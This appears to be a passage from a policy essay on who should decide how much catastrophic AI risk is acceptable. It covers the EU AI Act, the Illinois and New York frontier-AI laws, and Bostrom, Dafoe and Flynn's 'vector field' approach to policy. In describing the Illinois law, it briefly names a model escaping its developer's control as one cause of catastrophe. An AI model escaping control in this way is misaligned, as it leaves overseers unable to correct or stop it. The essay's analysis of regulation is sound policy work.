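The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has applied to general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission's power to fine their providers dates from 2 August 2026. Providers of the most capable models must evaluate them and must assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include serious harm to public health or safety. The Act sets no maximum probability for such harm. Companies that sign a code of practice published in July 2025 agree to write their own criteria for acceptable risk and to proceed only if a model meets them. If its own evaluation later raises serious concerns, the Commission can overrule the company by calling for more safeguards or the model's withdrawal,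 and can fine a provider that refuses.

Illinois Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its main duties, on safety frameworks and audits, begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* treats an incident as catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The causes it covers include AI help with weapons of mass destruction and a model's escape from its developer's control. Large developers must publish a framework that describes how they define "thresholds" for dangerous capabilities and what they do when a model reaches one. Because these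 thresholds are levels of capability rather than limits on probability, the state defines a catastrophe but leaves each developer to decide how likely one may be before it holds back. Alder and Cedar could both comply, even though one would deploy a model with a 10% risk and the other would refuse.

An outside auditor must check every year whether the developer has met these duties. The auditor can have no financial interest in the developer, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The audit covers compliance and internal controls, but no provision requires the auditor to judge whether the developer accepts too much risk. A developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. Since the duty applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum fine for a first violation is less than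 0.2% of a year's revenue. The law doesn't create a right for injured people to sue, but it leaves their rights under other laws intact.

New York came closest to setting a limit. The version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that the state legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned deploying any model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm" (Future of Privacy Forum, 2025). Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The ban set no numerical threshold for risk, but courts rather than developers would have had the final word on what "unreasonable" meant. If Cedar had argued that a 10% risk was reasonable, a court could have disagreed.

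Industry groups opposed the bill. According to IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*, the AI Alliance argued that developers can't foresee every harm and that the paperwork would distract them from existing safety work. The group also predicted that companies would withhold advanced models from New York.

A bill introduced in the New York State Assembly (2026) in January removed the ban. It repealed the original article and replaced it with one that, like the Illinois law, has large developers define their own thresholds. The state enacted the change as Senate Bill S8828, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) gives 1 January 2027 as the effective date. A new state office can adopt rules to implement the law, but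 because the law's duties concern disclosure, it is not clear that the office could use those rules to limit risk.

| Law | Status in October 2026 | Who sets the acceptable level of risk |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | In force | The developer, unless the Commission overrules it |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed; takes effect in 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 | The developer |
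| New York's RAISE Act, as first passed | Replaced before it took effect | The state, through courts applying the word "unreasonable" |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Takes effect in 2027 | The developer |

The two state laws are better suited to estimation error than to value disagreement. Both forbid materially false statements about catastrophic risk and require developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours. These rules should give officials and rival companies better evidence, and they make it harder for a developer to slant its account of the danger. They don't stop a developer from accepting a 10% risk that it has described accurately.

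These laws also require developers to keep their published commitments, but developers can change those commitments without anyone's permission. A developer that loosens its framework only has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Under such a law, Anthropic would have had to publish its reasons for revising its promise to pause, but it could still have made the change.

Developers will probably apply the state rules well beyond those states. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as a de facto national standard, because companies deploy their models across the country. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard*, a critique of the California law, that federal agencies should be able to set standards and enforce them. That would transfer part of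 the decision from developers to government.

### Objections to giving the state the decision

Regulators have values and interests too. An official who approves a system that then causes a disaster may lose her job, while one who delays a useful system seldom hears from the people it would have helped. Officials may also want to work for the industry later. Governments have their own reasons to want powerful AI, including military ones, and both the Illinois and New York texts exclude the federal government's lawful activity from their definitions of catastrophic risk. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to existing institutions sometimes means deferring to biased ones.

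This is a good reason to limit regulators' powers, but developers also have interests, usually larger ones. Voters can replace a government and courts can overturn its decisions, whereas a company answers mainly to its owners. This argument holds only where elections and courts function, and it gives little reassurance to people in other countries, who face the same risk but can't vote in those elections.

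Requiring permission can also stop good projects. This is most likely when several authorities each have a veto, because the most cautious one then decides, just as it does when several companies can each block a step. Governments could avoid much of this problem by deciding jointly by majority vote instead of requiring several separate licences.

Critics can also point to history. Bostrom and colleagues concede that dissidents and mavericks brought about much of what people now regard as progress, often against the wishes of existing institutions. They suggest that scholars in earlier centuries may have deferred too much to authority, and that the unilateralist's curse partly corrected this. They think the correction may be less necessary now, because science rewards originality. Requiring official approval for all unconventional research would still have serious drawbacks. The case for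 regulation covers only steps that could gravely harm people who haven't accepted the risk, above all where nobody could undo the harm.

A rule may also entrench one moral view. A limit of 1% writes the values of cautious people into law, and it overrides Cedar, the woman with the fatal illness, and anyone else who would accept a higher risk. Majorities have often been wrong about morality, and the law may make it harder for them to learn. But having no limit isn't neutral either, because the most permissive developer's values then determine the risk everyone faces. A legislature can raise a limit that proves too strict, or give it an expiry date, but it can't reverse the deaths a catastrophe causes. A permanent ban on advanced AI would need a stronger defence than a temporary limit, since it would close off a possible future for good.

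### Policies that many value systems can endorse

Governments might avoid some of these disputes by looking for policies that people with very different values could support. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) call their method a "vector field" approach. Each point in the field stands for a moral or political position, and an arrow at that point shows how superintelligent AI should change the policies that someone in that position favours.

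The paper's example is economic equality. People disagree about how much emphasis, *X*, a government should put on it today. The method looks for a simple function, *f*, such that anyone who now favours emphasis *X* should favour *f*(*X*) in the special circumstances that superintelligence would bring. If *f* adds the same amount to every *X*, socialists and libertarians should both want more emphasis on equality than they do now, though they would still disagree about the total. The method fails if every position needs its own separate answer, since *f* would then be only a list of those answers.

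Safety is a promising subject for this approach. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn argue that superintelligence could bring a substantial risk of destruction, including extinction, so policymakers should give careful safety work more weight than in ordinary circumstances. They also recommend preparing for coordination failures, such as a race in which developers cut back on testing. Alder and Cedar could both support these measures. So could a version of Elm that welcomes only conscious successors, because a careless launch might produce successors that aren't conscious.

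People disagree more about how soon superintelligence should arrive. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn want its benefits to arrive eventually, and preferably soon enough for people alive today to enjoy them. They write that how much weight the second aim deserves depends on an actor's values. Someone who cares a great deal about her own long-term survival may want superintelligence early, while someone who cares mostly about future generations can wait.

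So people can use the method to agree on the direction of policy and still disagree about the amount. Suppose the risks of AI give everyone a reason to double spending on safety. A government that Alder advised might go from 10% of its AI budget to 20%, and one that Cedar advised from 2% to 4%. Each would be right by its own values to spend more, but they would still disagree about how much to spend. Agreement on direction helps even less with a decision on whether to release a particular system, because people who all want more caution can still disagree about whether 10% is too much.

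The result also depends on which positions are included. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn aim to be somewhat neutral between many commonly held moral views, ideologies and "private interests amongst influential actors". A policy that suits influential actors has a better chance of becoming law. But most of the people whom developers put at risk lack the developers' influence, so a government that used the method would also have to consult people with no influence over AI.
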